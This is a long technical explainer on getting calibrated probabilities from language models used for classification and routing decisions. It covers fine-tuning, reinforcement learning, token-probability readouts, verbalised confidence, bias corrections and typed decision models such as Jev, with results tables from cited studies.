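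1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples until the training loss converges.
2. Run this model on the other 30% and fit the temperature to its outputs there.
3. Discard the model, fine-tune a fresh one on all the examples, and apply the temperature from stage 2 to its outputs.

The procedure assumes that the final model is about as overconfident as the discarded one, which was mostly true. The table gives Llama's relative scores with the largest training sets. The early-stopping column is for a model retrained on all the data for the number of steps that worked best on a held-out part.

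| Task | Labels | Error, trained to convergence | Error, early stopping | Log loss, trained to convergence | Log loss, early stopping | Log loss, three-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 512 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| News articles | 512 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 896 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Newsgroup posts | 1,280 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
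| Banking questions | 2,464 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The three-stage model makes the same choices as the one trained to convergence, because applying a temperature never changes the order of the options. It therefore has both the lowest error and the lowest log loss. Qwen, the larger model, showed the same pattern except with 32 film reviews, a case omitted from the paper's summary. There, its relative log loss was 0.32 before any adaptation, 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.53 after the full procedure. The temperature was estimated from about ten reviews, which is probably too few.

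The comparison also depends on the measure, since training to convergence and early stopping had about the same Brier score. Most of the damage from training to convergence therefore lies in a small number of answers where the model gave the correct class a probability close to zero, which log loss penalizes severely. Those answers may be harmless in a program whose threshold is 0.5, but they cost money in one that automatically pays invoices with a fraud probability below 0.01.

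### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Besides training on labels, a language model can be adapted to a decision task through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers each question many times, writing its reasoning before each answer, and training makes the attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on 500 examples each of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and of OpenAI's moderation data, where the model labels a message safe or unsafe. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token for its decision. The table gives accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three models.

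| Test set | Original model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Calibration-aware version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75%, 0.23 | 76%, 0.07 | 80%, 0.19 | 78%, 0.13 |
| OpenAI moderation | 79%, 0.19 | 86%, 0.04 | 89%, 0.11 | 89%, 0.08 |
| OpenBookQA (no training) | 86%, 0.12 | 87%, 0.05 | 91%, 0.08 | 93%, 0.03 |
| XSTest (no training) | 80%, 0.19 | 83%, 0.09 | 85%, 0.15 | 85%, 0.10 |

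Reinforcement learning produced more accurate but less well calibrated models than supervised fine-tuning. Like the original models, the reinforcement-trained models gave nearly all their answers a confidence close to 1, and their expected calibration error (ECE) fell mainly because more of those answers were right.

Two experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues explain why. In the first, they sampled 64 attempts per question from the original models. Between 95% and almost 100% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was correct. Reinforcement learning can only favour some attempts over others, and it had hardly any with lower probabilities to favour. In the second, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The decision flipped in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.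 The reasoning has determined the answer before the model reaches the decision token, so the token's probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not how likely the option is to be right.

Their calibration-aware version gives the reasoning tokens the usual reinforcement signal and the decision token a cross-entropy loss with a small weight. The target is 1 for the chosen answer if it was right, and an equal probability for every option if it was wrong. This keeps nearly all of the accuracy and removes some of the overconfidence, but the target still makes the model overconfident. For answers that are right with probability q among K options, the loss is lowest when the model gives them a probability of q + (1 − q)/K, which is 0.90 for a yes-or-no answer that is right 80% of the time. On the moderation data, this effect alone would account for between five and six points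 of overconfidence.

Ordinary recalibration with isotonic regression, fitted on held-out moderation cases, lowered the ECE of the standard reinforcement-trained models to about 0.05, compared with 0.08 from the new training alone. Using both gave about 0.03.

Yaldiz and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning gave good calibration, which seems to contradict Estienne and colleagues' results. Training length probably explains much of the difference. Yaldiz and colleagues trained for five epochs, about 80 steps, and kept the best checkpoint, which amounts to early stopping, whereas Estienne and colleagues trained until the loss converged. Yaldiz and colleagues also used the test set to choose the checkpoint, so all their trained models look somewhat better than they would in use.

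### What the remedies during training cost

Early stopping ends training when the loss on labeled held-out data stops improving. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split this loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the outputs. The two reach their minimum at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total loss is best for neither. In the results of Estienne and colleagues, early stopping led to a higher error rate on four of the five tasks. Berta and colleagues suggest fitting a temperature after every epoch, keeping the epoch with the lowest loss after that correction, and leaving calibration until after training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that a single further epoch could considerably change the quality of a fine-tuned model's confidence scores.

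Label smoothing softens the targets. With three classes, the target might be 0.9 for the labelled class and 0.05 for each of the others, so very large logits no longer reduce the loss. But the true probabilities no longer minimize the loss either. When a class is correct 99% of the time, the loss is lowest if the model gives it a probability of about 0.89. Desai and Durrett found that smoothing raised BERT's ECE on familiar data from about 0.025 to between 0.06 and 0.10. On the misleading story continuations, where far less confidence was warranted, it cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.119 to 0.021. Smoothing lowers a model's confidence everywhere, which helps only where that confidence was too high. The right amount of smoothing also differs between tasks, and finding it takes several training runs.

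Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ, so cases the model already gets right with high confidence add little to the loss. In Xie and colleagues' tests on three image datasets, it lowered the ECE from 0.034 to 0.018, from 0.092 to 0.018 and from 0.055 to 0.016. Accuracy fell by 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5 points. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule either. With two classes, γ = 2 and a true probability of 0.9, its expected value is lowest at a predicted probability of about 0.70. It can still improve calibration because this pull towards the middle offsets the overconfidence from overfitting, but the two effects need not be equal.

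A team can build an ensemble without changing the loss by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their probabilities. The models agree on clear cases. On an ambiguous one, three overconfident models might return 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10, which average to 0.68, a less confident prediction than any of the three. Five models require five training runs, and every invoice has to pass through all five. A team can train a single model to imitate the ensemble's averages, so that each invoice passes through only one model, but it still has to build the ensemble first.

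## How can a probability be read from a prompted language model?

Suppose a software company receives a support ticket: "You charged me twice this month, and now the app won't open." A program has to send it to the billing, technical or account team. A prompted LLM produces probabilities only for the next token, so the program has to derive a probability for each team. It can read the probabilities of short codes that stand for the teams, have the model write a probability, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model whether a proposed answer is true. These methods can give different numbers for the same ticket because each measures something different.

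### Reading the probabilities of option codes

The option-probability readout takes four steps:

1. The program builds a prompt from the ticket, the question "Which team should handle this?", one line per team ("A. billing", "B. technical", "C. account") and an instruction to answer with the letter only.
2. The model processes the prompt once and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Say A gets 0.45, B gets 0.24, C gets 0.06 and all other tokens share 0.25.
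3. The program discards everything except the three letters.
4. It divides each letter's probability by their sum, 0.75, which gives 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08.

If p is the next-token distribution and ℓ_j is the code of option j, the result for option j is

p̃_j = p(ℓ_j) / m, where m = p(ℓ_1) + … + p(ℓ_K)

The model generates no text, so each decision takes a single forward pass. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) implements the whole method in a short script using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

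The sum m is a useful check because a low m means that the model would have written something else at that point. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, describe AnyJev, an open-source tool that applies this readout to open language models. They call m the answer mass and inspect it before accuracy. Their prompt for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at first ended just before a formatting marker that the model writes ahead of any answer. The answer mass rounded to 0.000, but the answers still looked plausible after rescaling. In their benchmark the median m was at least 0.995 for every model, so the 0.75 in the ticket example would be a reason to fix the prompt.

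Codes of more than one token need extra care. Rafe and Das label the options o1, o2, up to o150 on their largest task, so "o1" is also the beginning of "o10" and "o100". They give the model the start of a JSON reply and score each code by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens and of the token that closes the field. The closing token distinguishes "o1" from the longer codes that begin with it.

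The rescaled number is the chance that the model writes a particular letter, given that it writes one of the three. It matches the chance that billing is the right team only if the model writes "A" about as often as "A" is correct on tickets like this one. The two chances can differ widely. Tahir asked Qwen3-1.7B whether a bat is most likely to be found in a cave, a baseball game, an attic, a zoo or a sporting goods store. The question has no clear answer, but the model gave the cave a probability of 0.998. On 1,221 common-sense questions, the model gave 809 answers a confidence above 0.9. Those answers had an average confidence of 0.986, but only 70% of them were right.

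### Probabilities written in the reply

The program can also prompt the model to write the probabilities as text. The prompt describes a JSON object with a field for each team. The model fills in the fields with, say, 0.85 for billing, 0.10 for technical and 0.05 for account, and the program parses the result. This method works through any interface that returns text, which is a large part of why it is popular.

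A prompted model can state a probability in its answer, generating the digits one token at a time like any other text. The stated number need not match the probability that the same model assigns to an answer token, such as 0.60 for the letter A. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that the two kinds of confidence are not interchangeable, since either can be well calibrated while the other is not. The probabilities a model states for a set of options also need not add up to one. Rafe and Das told Qwen3-14B that they would rescale its values, and 4,601 of its 10,004 answers did not add up to one, of which 3,525 were on a percent scale.

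Developers often use constrained decoding to make the reply fit the schema. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest. The reply is then valid, but its probabilities can still be wrong, because the schema accepts both 0.05 and 0.95 for billing. Constrained decoding can also hide that a ticket is unclear, because a model that would most likely have said so has to name a team instead.

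A schema also enforces only the constraints written into it. Rafe and Das used constrained decoding, but on a task with 150 possible intents, Qwen3.6-27B wrote the option's description along with its code in 160 of 600 replies. Their schema evidently allowed any text as a code. Their parser rejected these replies and scored them as if the model had given every option the same probability, which put its accuracy at 0.683. When they accepted such codes, its accuracy was 0.907. Mistral-Small-24B made the same mistake in 382 of 498 replies about emotions, and accepting those codes raised its accuracy there from 0.243 to 0.464. Gemma-4-31B made almost no format errors on any task. A schema that lists the permitted codes would prevent this mistake, as would the option-probability readout, because there the program supplies the codes.

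### Why stated probabilities are so coarse

In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked three models for probabilities on 11 yes-or-no datasets. Each model wrote only 16 to 23 different numbers in total, most of them ending in 0 or 5. One of the three had open weights, and its token probabilities for the same decisions took 41,671 different values. Beyazit and colleagues suspect that the models copy people's habit of giving round numbers.

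When a model gives only a few distinct confidence values, a program has few thresholds to choose from. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The model used eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Suppose a program must reach 98% accuracy on the sentences it decides itself and can pass the others to a person. Passing on the 23.6% with the lowest confidence gave 97.9% accuracy on the sentences it kept. The next available threshold passed on 39.7%, because many sentences had the same score.

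A prompt can make a model produce more distinct values but rank cases less accurately. Beyazit and colleagues told one model to extract numerical features from each case and then combine them with a weighted formula. The number of distinct values rose from 28 to 179, but the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66. They also tried adding a random amount to each stated probability, too small to change the order of cases with different scores. This lets a program pass on exactly 30% of its tickets, for example, but chance decides which of the tied tickets it passes on.

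A better remedy is available when the interface returns token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each digit the model wrote with the average over all the digits it could have written:

confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the model writes "95". If its probabilities for the tens digit were 0.5 for 9, 0.4 for 8 and 0.1 for 7, the tens contribute a weighted average of 84. If its probabilities for the units digit were 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0, the units add 4, and the confidence becomes 88%. The units probabilities strictly apply only after a 9, but the tens digit matters far more. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different values, and the program could reach 98% accuracy by passing on 28.1% of the sentences. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same idea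 to a single digit after the decimal point.

### Counting votes and checking a proposed answer

The program gets a vote share by sending the ticket 20 times with the sampling temperature at 1, where the model picks tokens in proportion to its own probabilities. If 12 replies name billing, six name technical and two name account, the shares are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Beyazit and colleagues point out that this share approaches the answer's token probability as the number of samples grows. If the model answers directly, 20 calls therefore only estimate a number that one readout of the token probabilities would give exactly. A true share of 0.60 will typically come out about 0.11 too high or too low. An answer with a token probability of 0.97 gets all 20 votes more than half the time, so the vote share can't reliably distinguish it from an answer at 0.999.

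Merdjanovska and colleagues used only four samples, which leaves even fewer possible scores. They also show that an evaluation can easily overrate such a method. To summarise how accuracy improves as a program passes on more cases, many papers draw straight lines between the available thresholds, although no threshold can produce the points in between. On Qwen3-32B, vote shares ranked first among five methods with these lines but last without them, only slightly ahead of random scores.

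Votes make more sense when the model reasons before it answers. If r stands for one piece of reasoning, then

P(billing) = Σ_r P(r) × P(billing | r)

A token probability read after the reasoning is P(billing | r) for only one r, and Yaldiz and colleagues found that it is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Repeatedly sampling the whole reply, including the reasoning, estimates the sum. The program can also average the probabilities stated in the samples. In Beyazit and colleagues' tests with Claude 3 Sonnet, averaging 20 stated probabilities raised the number of distinct values from 15 to 2,291.

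The remaining method needs a second prompt. After getting an answer, the program shows the model the ticket with "Proposed answer: billing" and asks whether this is true or false. The confidence is the probability of "True", rescaled so that it and the probability of "False" add up to one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) credits this method, P(True), to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. It measures how likely the model is to call a proposed answer true. If the program checks each team separately, the three results need not add up to one. For the ticket they might be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which is reasonable if both billing and technical need to work on it, but the program would still have to choose one team.

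Models can assign too high a probability to answers they are shown. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, and asked for the probability that each was right. On average, the stated probabilities were too high.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* lists comparisons that disagree about which method works best. In one, stated probabilities were better calibrated than sampled ones. In another, token probabilities worked better for less common questions, and in a third, agreement between samples worked better than stated confidence. The paper's own experiments show that the result can depend on how the methods are compared, even when the answers are the same.

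### Which interfaces return token probabilities?

The choice of method often depends on the vendor. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) report in *JEV versus LLMs* that, in autumn 2026, most interfaces that returned token probabilities gave them only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. For GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, the limit was five, and the interface returned none when the model reasoned before answering. Anthropic didn't report token probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues also list OpenAI among the companies that return none, but this is too broad, because Denney and DiGiuseppe obtained and analysed token probabilities from GPT-6 Luna.

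A limit of five is enough for three teams, but with nine, at least four get no probability, and their true values could be 0.02 or 0.00002. Unless the program assigns those teams a minimum probability, the log loss is infinite whenever one of them is the correct one. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no such limit, and it can compute token probabilities even after the model has reasoned. Services that host open models often impose their own limits.

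### Synonyms, letters and list order

Token probabilities also depend on how the program writes the options. Suppose the program skips the letters and compares the probabilities of the team names as the first word of the reply. The model might give "technical" 0.30, "billing" 0.25, "payments" 0.20 and "refunds" 0.10. A program that compares only the official names picks technical, although the model put 0.55 on words for the billing team. In 2021 Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface-form competition, in which different wordings of one answer take probability from each other. An option can also score lower because its name is rare or takes many tokens to write.

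Qwen3.5-9B chose the correct intent for 78.2% of requests when Rafe and Das scored the intents by their codes, but for only 10.5% when they scored the short descriptions. They don't separate the causes of this gap, but the descriptions vary in length and in how common their words are, while the codes hardly vary in either.

Codes introduce their own biases. Zhang and colleagues found that models give "Yes" more probability than "No", and earlier letters more than later ones, whatever the input. Models also favour some positions in the list. Averaged over 11 models, reversing a list of 20 options changed the answer in about a third of cases. If a company used such a model to assign tickets, re-sorting the list of teams would send some tickets to a different team.

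Codes that carry a meaning are even riskier. Rafe and Das swapped the "yes" and "no" codes, so that each went with the description of the opposite meaning, and left the descriptions unchanged. A model that followed the descriptions would have kept all its choices. On workflow questions, Gemma-4-31B changed 17% of its choices, and Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B changed between 40% and 49%.

### Corrections that need no labels

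Label bias shows up as an average tendency towards one code, so a program can estimate it and divide it out. If q_j is the probability that the model tends to give code j regardless of the ticket, the corrected value is proportional to

p̃_j / q_j^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the tendency to remove. Two methods differ in how they estimate q. Contextual calibration feeds the model an input with no content, such as an empty ticket, and records the probabilities it gives anyway. Batch calibration averages the model's probabilities over many real, unlabelled tickets. Suppose that average is 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C. With α = 1, the ticket's 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08 become 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

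The weakness of batch calibration is that the average reflects both the model's bias and how often each answer is correct. If half of all tickets are about billing, an average of 0.50 for A may be right, and the correction then lowers the probability of the most common correct answer. Zhang and colleagues use batch calibration with α = 0.75, a value they chose with labelled data from other questions. On a mixed set of 46,320 decisions, it lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 67.6% to 65.6%.

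Position bias is easier to remove, because the program controls the order of the list. AnyJev asks the question once for each rotation of the options, so that every option appears in every position, and averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a model without position bias would give 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, but whichever team comes first gets its odds multiplied by 1.5:

| List order | Billing | Technical | Account |
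|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, technical, account | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Technical, account, billing | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Account, billing, technical | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Average of the logarithms, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With the second order, the ticket goes to a different team, but the average recovers the original probabilities exactly. In general, suppose the logit of option i in position j is c_i + b_j, where c_i depends only on the option and b_j only on the position. Over K rotations, the position terms add up to the same total for every option, b_1 + … + b_K. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax, so only the c_i affect the result. An ordinary average of the probabilities doesn't cancel the position terms in this way.

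Zhang and colleagues tested both corrections on two tasks with 20 options and on a yes-or-no task of detecting attempts to hijack a model through its input. The figures are averages over 11 models for the first two tasks and 8 for the third, on which three models failed the answer-mass check.

| | Banking questions (20 options) | Newsgroup posts (20 options) | Hijack detection (2 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
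| Accuracy, plain readout | 0.665 | 0.609 | 0.720 |
| Accuracy, rotations | 0.737 | 0.668 | 0.733 |
| Accuracy, rotations and batch calibration | 0.752 | 0.675 | 0.762 |
| Answers changed by reversing the list, plain readout | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| Answers changed by reversing the list, rotations | 14% | 18% | 0% |
| ECE, plain readout | 0.251 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
| ECE, rotations and batch calibration | 0.223 | 0.285 | 0.170 |

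The rotations helped all 11 models on both of the longer lists. The zero in the last column follows from the method, because reversing two options is itself a rotation. With 20 options some order dependence remains, so position can't simply add a constant to each logit, and which options are next to each other also matters. The rotations can improve accuracy less when there are few options, and they made no measurable difference to accuracy on a public benchmark whose questions had 3.6 options on average.

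Despite their names, contextual and batch calibration don't make probabilities match observed frequencies. They barely changed the ECE on either of the 20-option tasks, and it stayed above 0.2. Lowering it further required fitting a temperature on labelled cases.

Rotating a long list also takes a lot of computation, because K options need K passes. AnyJev therefore starts with rotations that are far apart and stops once the leading option is far enough ahead. The program can choose the stopping point on unlabelled tickets by comparing the early answer with the answer from all the rotations. On a routing question with 18 options, AnyJev used 7.3 rotations on average, made 2.2 times as many decisions per second and gave the same answer as the full set in 98.7% of cases. Choosing the stopping point on one group of tickets and testing it on another gives a more reliable guarantee but raised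 the average to 10.6 rotations.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to eliminate the effect of option order by preventing the options from influencing one another inside the model. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the routing question then fell to 4%, which is below chance, compared with 63% for the rotation average. The model evidently needs to compare the options to choose between them.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

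Even without any bias towards letters or positions, the probabilities may be too extreme, and the way companies train chatbots is a large part of the reason. Pretraining minimises log loss, so if "billing" comes next in 60% of similar texts, the model does best to give it 0.60. Preference training has a different aim. People, or a model trained to imitate them, compare replies, and training makes the preferred replies more likely. Suppose raters would accept "billing" for 60% of such tickets and "technical" for the other 40%, and the model writes "billing" with probability p. Its expected reward is

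0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This keeps rising until p = 1, so always giving the more popular answer earns the most reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which keeps p below 1 but still above 0.60.

OpenAI reported the effect for GPT-4 in 2023. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite its figures for part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points to preference training as the cause. It tests whether models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, regardless of wording. Pretrained models were calibrated in this sense, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. A model trained further only to imitate good replies, using log loss as in pretraining, stayed fairly well calibrated. A model trained with direct preference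 optimisation, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, was clearly miscalibrated.

This training can also distort stated probabilities. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite a 2025 finding that the reward models used in it give higher scores to replies that sound confident, whatever their quality. In Michael and colleagues' tests of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, the average stated confidence was 88% and the accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions, so subtracting the same amount from every stated probability would not correct both errors.

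Newer models differ widely in how often they give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked two of them which of two European parties was further to the right. GPT-6 Luna gave 74% of its answers a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99, while Qwen3.8-27B did so for 16%. Gemma-4-31B resembles GPT-6 Luna, and a threshold cannot separate cases whose scores are all close to 1. In Rafe and Das's tests, Gemma's top option had a probability of at least 0.999 in 78% of workflow decisions, although it was right in only 74% of them.

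The evidence is mixed for models that reason before answering. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that pretrained models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. Separately, *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found, mostly on mathematics, that a widely used form of reinforcement learning makes calibration worse. The paper attributes this to an update that depends only on whether an attempt earned its reward, which does nothing to make the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

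Stated probabilities from reasoning models can still be well calibrated. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age of death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The groups also differ in size and developer, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison because its reasoning model R1 was built on the same pretrained model as its chat model V3. R1 had an ECE of 0.031 and gave round numbers 29% of the time, while V3 had an ECE of 0.124 and always gave round numbers. But in this task the model can judge how hard each question is from the margin, since a guess is less likely to be within one year than within 20. A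 support ticket has no such indication of difficulty, and in other work that Denney and DiGiuseppe cite, reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

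## What is a typed decision model?

A program sends a typed decision model a case and one or more questions with their possible answers, and gets back probabilities instead of text. The vendor takes care of writing the prompt, choosing the option codes and checking the answer mass, which a developer using the option-probability readout has to do. TypeSafe AI introduced this interface with Jev, which it released in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

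### Three types of question

The case is called the state. It can be plain text or a JSON object, such as a support ticket with the customer's payment history. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question about it:

- A Choice picks one option from a list of up to 255. It returns the chosen option, a probability for every option and a confidence value.
- A Score places the state on an ordered scale of 2 to 10 described levels. It returns a probability for every level, their weighted average and a confidence value.
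- A Noul asks whether a statement is true and returns only the probability of yes.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records four answers about one support ticket, from a customer whose payout had failed for the third time in a week. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the ticket belonged with the billing team, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply today and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a scale of calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry, it gave 0.66 to "frustrated", with an average level of 2.34. If the levels are numbered from 0, the other 0.34 must have gone to "angry". Jev produced all four answers in 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to write similar answers as text, without probabilities.

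The confidence value isn't the chance that the answer is right. For K options with a highest probability of p, Jev's documentation defines it as

confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

The confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With two options and a highest probability of 0.75, the confidence is 0.50. A program that applies the cost thresholds from the first section should therefore use the probability rather than the confidence.

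Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel, and no answer affects another. TypeSafe AI recommends limiting each question to one narrow point and combining the results in code. For an invoice, one question might be whether the bank account is new, and another whether the amount is unusual. The code can't multiply the two probabilities to get the chance of both, because new accounts and unusual amounts may tend to occur together.

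Almeida writes in the launch post that Jev "can't hallucinate". That is true in the sense that Jev can't return an option the program didn't declare, but it can still give a high probability to a wrong option.

### How the models turn options into logits

Husain and Saha list four commercial successors: Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API. Rafe and Das report that Clef's models are open and that its developers trained them on their own synthetic data. They also mention a community leaderboard that compares Jev with 70 open decision models and reproductions.

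TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's design. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, sent Jev about 10,000 requests and inferred that it reads its probabilities from the internal representations of a pretrained language model. The open models have published designs, and all of them take the options as part of the input and compute a logit for each one. They can't store a column of weights for each option, as a fine-tuned classifier's head does for each class, because the options aren't known until the request arrives.

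Laya uses an option-marker scorer. Its input contains a marker token for each option, and an encoder reads the state, the question and all the options together. The encoder's vector m_j at the marker of option j then reflects both the option's description and the state. A single set of weights w scores every marker:

z_j = w · m_j

Because w isn't specific to any option, it also works for new ones. But the whole list of options has to fit into the input. The English version of Laya has room for 192 tokens of option text, and it rejected all 800 requests in which Rafe and Das offered 150 intents.

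Kev uses a pointer head. The model produces one vector d for the decision and one vector o_j for each option, and the head measures how well they match. In its simplest form, the logit is

z_j = d · o_j

The third design, letter logits, is the option-probability readout with further training. The options have the letters A, B, C and so on, and the model uses the weights its output layer already has for those letters. If h is the model's vector at the point where the answer is due, then

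z_j = w_(letter j) · h

The model decider-2b works this way, and Nimble-9B similarly reads a single-token code. A related model, this-that-model-1.0, compares h with the embedding of the option's name, so the wording of the name directly affects the logit. In every design, a softmax over the options' logits gives the probabilities.

| Model | Starting model | Source of the logits | Stored temperature |
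|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (English) | ModernBERT-large | Option markers | Varies with question type and number of options |
| Kev-9B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Pointer head | 2.30 |
| decider-2b | Qwen3.5-2B-Base | Letter logits | 1.30 |
| this-that-model-1.0 | decider-2b | Embeddings of option names | None |
| Nimble-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Single-token codes | 1.0 |

The model divides its logits by the stored temperature to correct overconfidence. Suppose one option's logit is 7 higher than the others, which are all equal. With three options, Kev-9B's temperature of 2.30 lowers the top probability from 0.998 to 0.91. With 150 options, it lowers it from 0.88 to 0.12. Kev's developers fitted the temperature on questions with few options. On the 150 intents, the temperature raised Kev-9B's ECE from 0.051 to 0.377.

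### What the calibration claim rests on

TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). The aim is for answers given a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. TypeSafe hasn't published the reward. Laya's developers use the same name for reinforcement learning with proper scoring rules as the reward, which shows how such a method can work.

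Like preference training, training that rewards only correct answers pushes the probability of the most likely option towards 1. If the reward is a proper score, the average reward is highest when the model gives the true probability, so the training has the same optimum as ordinary training on a proper loss. It also has the same limits, so the probabilities can still be wrong on cases unlike the training data.

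In the launch post, Almeida explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". This describes discrimination rather than calibration. The invoice model that gave every fraudulent invoice a probability of 0.06 and every genuine one 0.01 would meet a standard like this, although its probabilities were badly wrong.

The standard used to judge answers also matters. In *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, paddo (2026) objects that TypeSafe's launch evaluations measured agreement with GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 instead of correctness, and that TypeSafe had published no calibration curve. Agreement with a good model is informative, but it isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose Jev gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.95, a larger model agrees with 95 of them, and the larger model is right on 90 of the 100. The stated probability matches the rate of agreement, but between 85 and 95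 of Jev's answers could be correct.

Some independent tests have the same weakness. The workflow benchmark that Rafe and Das use, typed-decisions, takes its reference answers from three samples of a model with roughly four billion parameters. A fresh sample from that model matches a reference built from its other samples only 73.5% of the time. Jev's ECE of 0.033 on this benchmark therefore measures how well its probabilities predict that fairly small model's answers.

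Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, makes a more basic objection. Calibration depends on the mix of cases, but Jev gives every company the same probability for the same email and question, regardless of what other mail the company receives. Molas concludes that users should treat the outputs as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled data. The argument is sound, but it applies to any fixed model, including a classifier that a company trained on last year's invoices. It also doesn't show how large the errors are in practice.

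### Jev on 37 public datasets

Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 datasets, at a cost of $9.15. They wrote one question template per dataset, tried each template on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. They sent the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and got these models' probabilities with the option-probability readout.

Jev did better than Qwen on 27 datasets, worse on nine and the same on one. The confidence intervals didn't overlap in 11 of Jev's leads, but they overlapped in all nine of Qwen's. Jev beat Gemma on all 37 datasets. Jev was strongest on short English texts, with 96.5% accuracy on film reviews and 95.5% on choosing plausible continuations. In a reading test in 122 languages, its accuracy was 97.2% in English, 91.1% in the median language and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

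Calibration depended on the type of question. The table gives the ECE for each type, pooled over all answers, and then the plain average over the 33 datasets that had a Choice or a Noul.

| ECE | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One Noul per request | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| One Noul for each of many labels | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average over datasets | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

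The pooled ECE for Choice is 0.028. Three large datasets supplied 63% of the answers behind that figure, but the median ECE across the 22 Choice datasets is also 0.028. The mean is 0.061 because a few datasets had much higher ECEs, up to 0.279.

Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and most overconfident where it was least accurate. The worst case was a set of social media posts whose emotion labels came from hashtags, so some of Jev's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Label errors probably don't explain all of the overconfidence, because Rafe and Das tested Jev on comments whose emotion labels several raters had agreed on, and its ECE was still 0.203.

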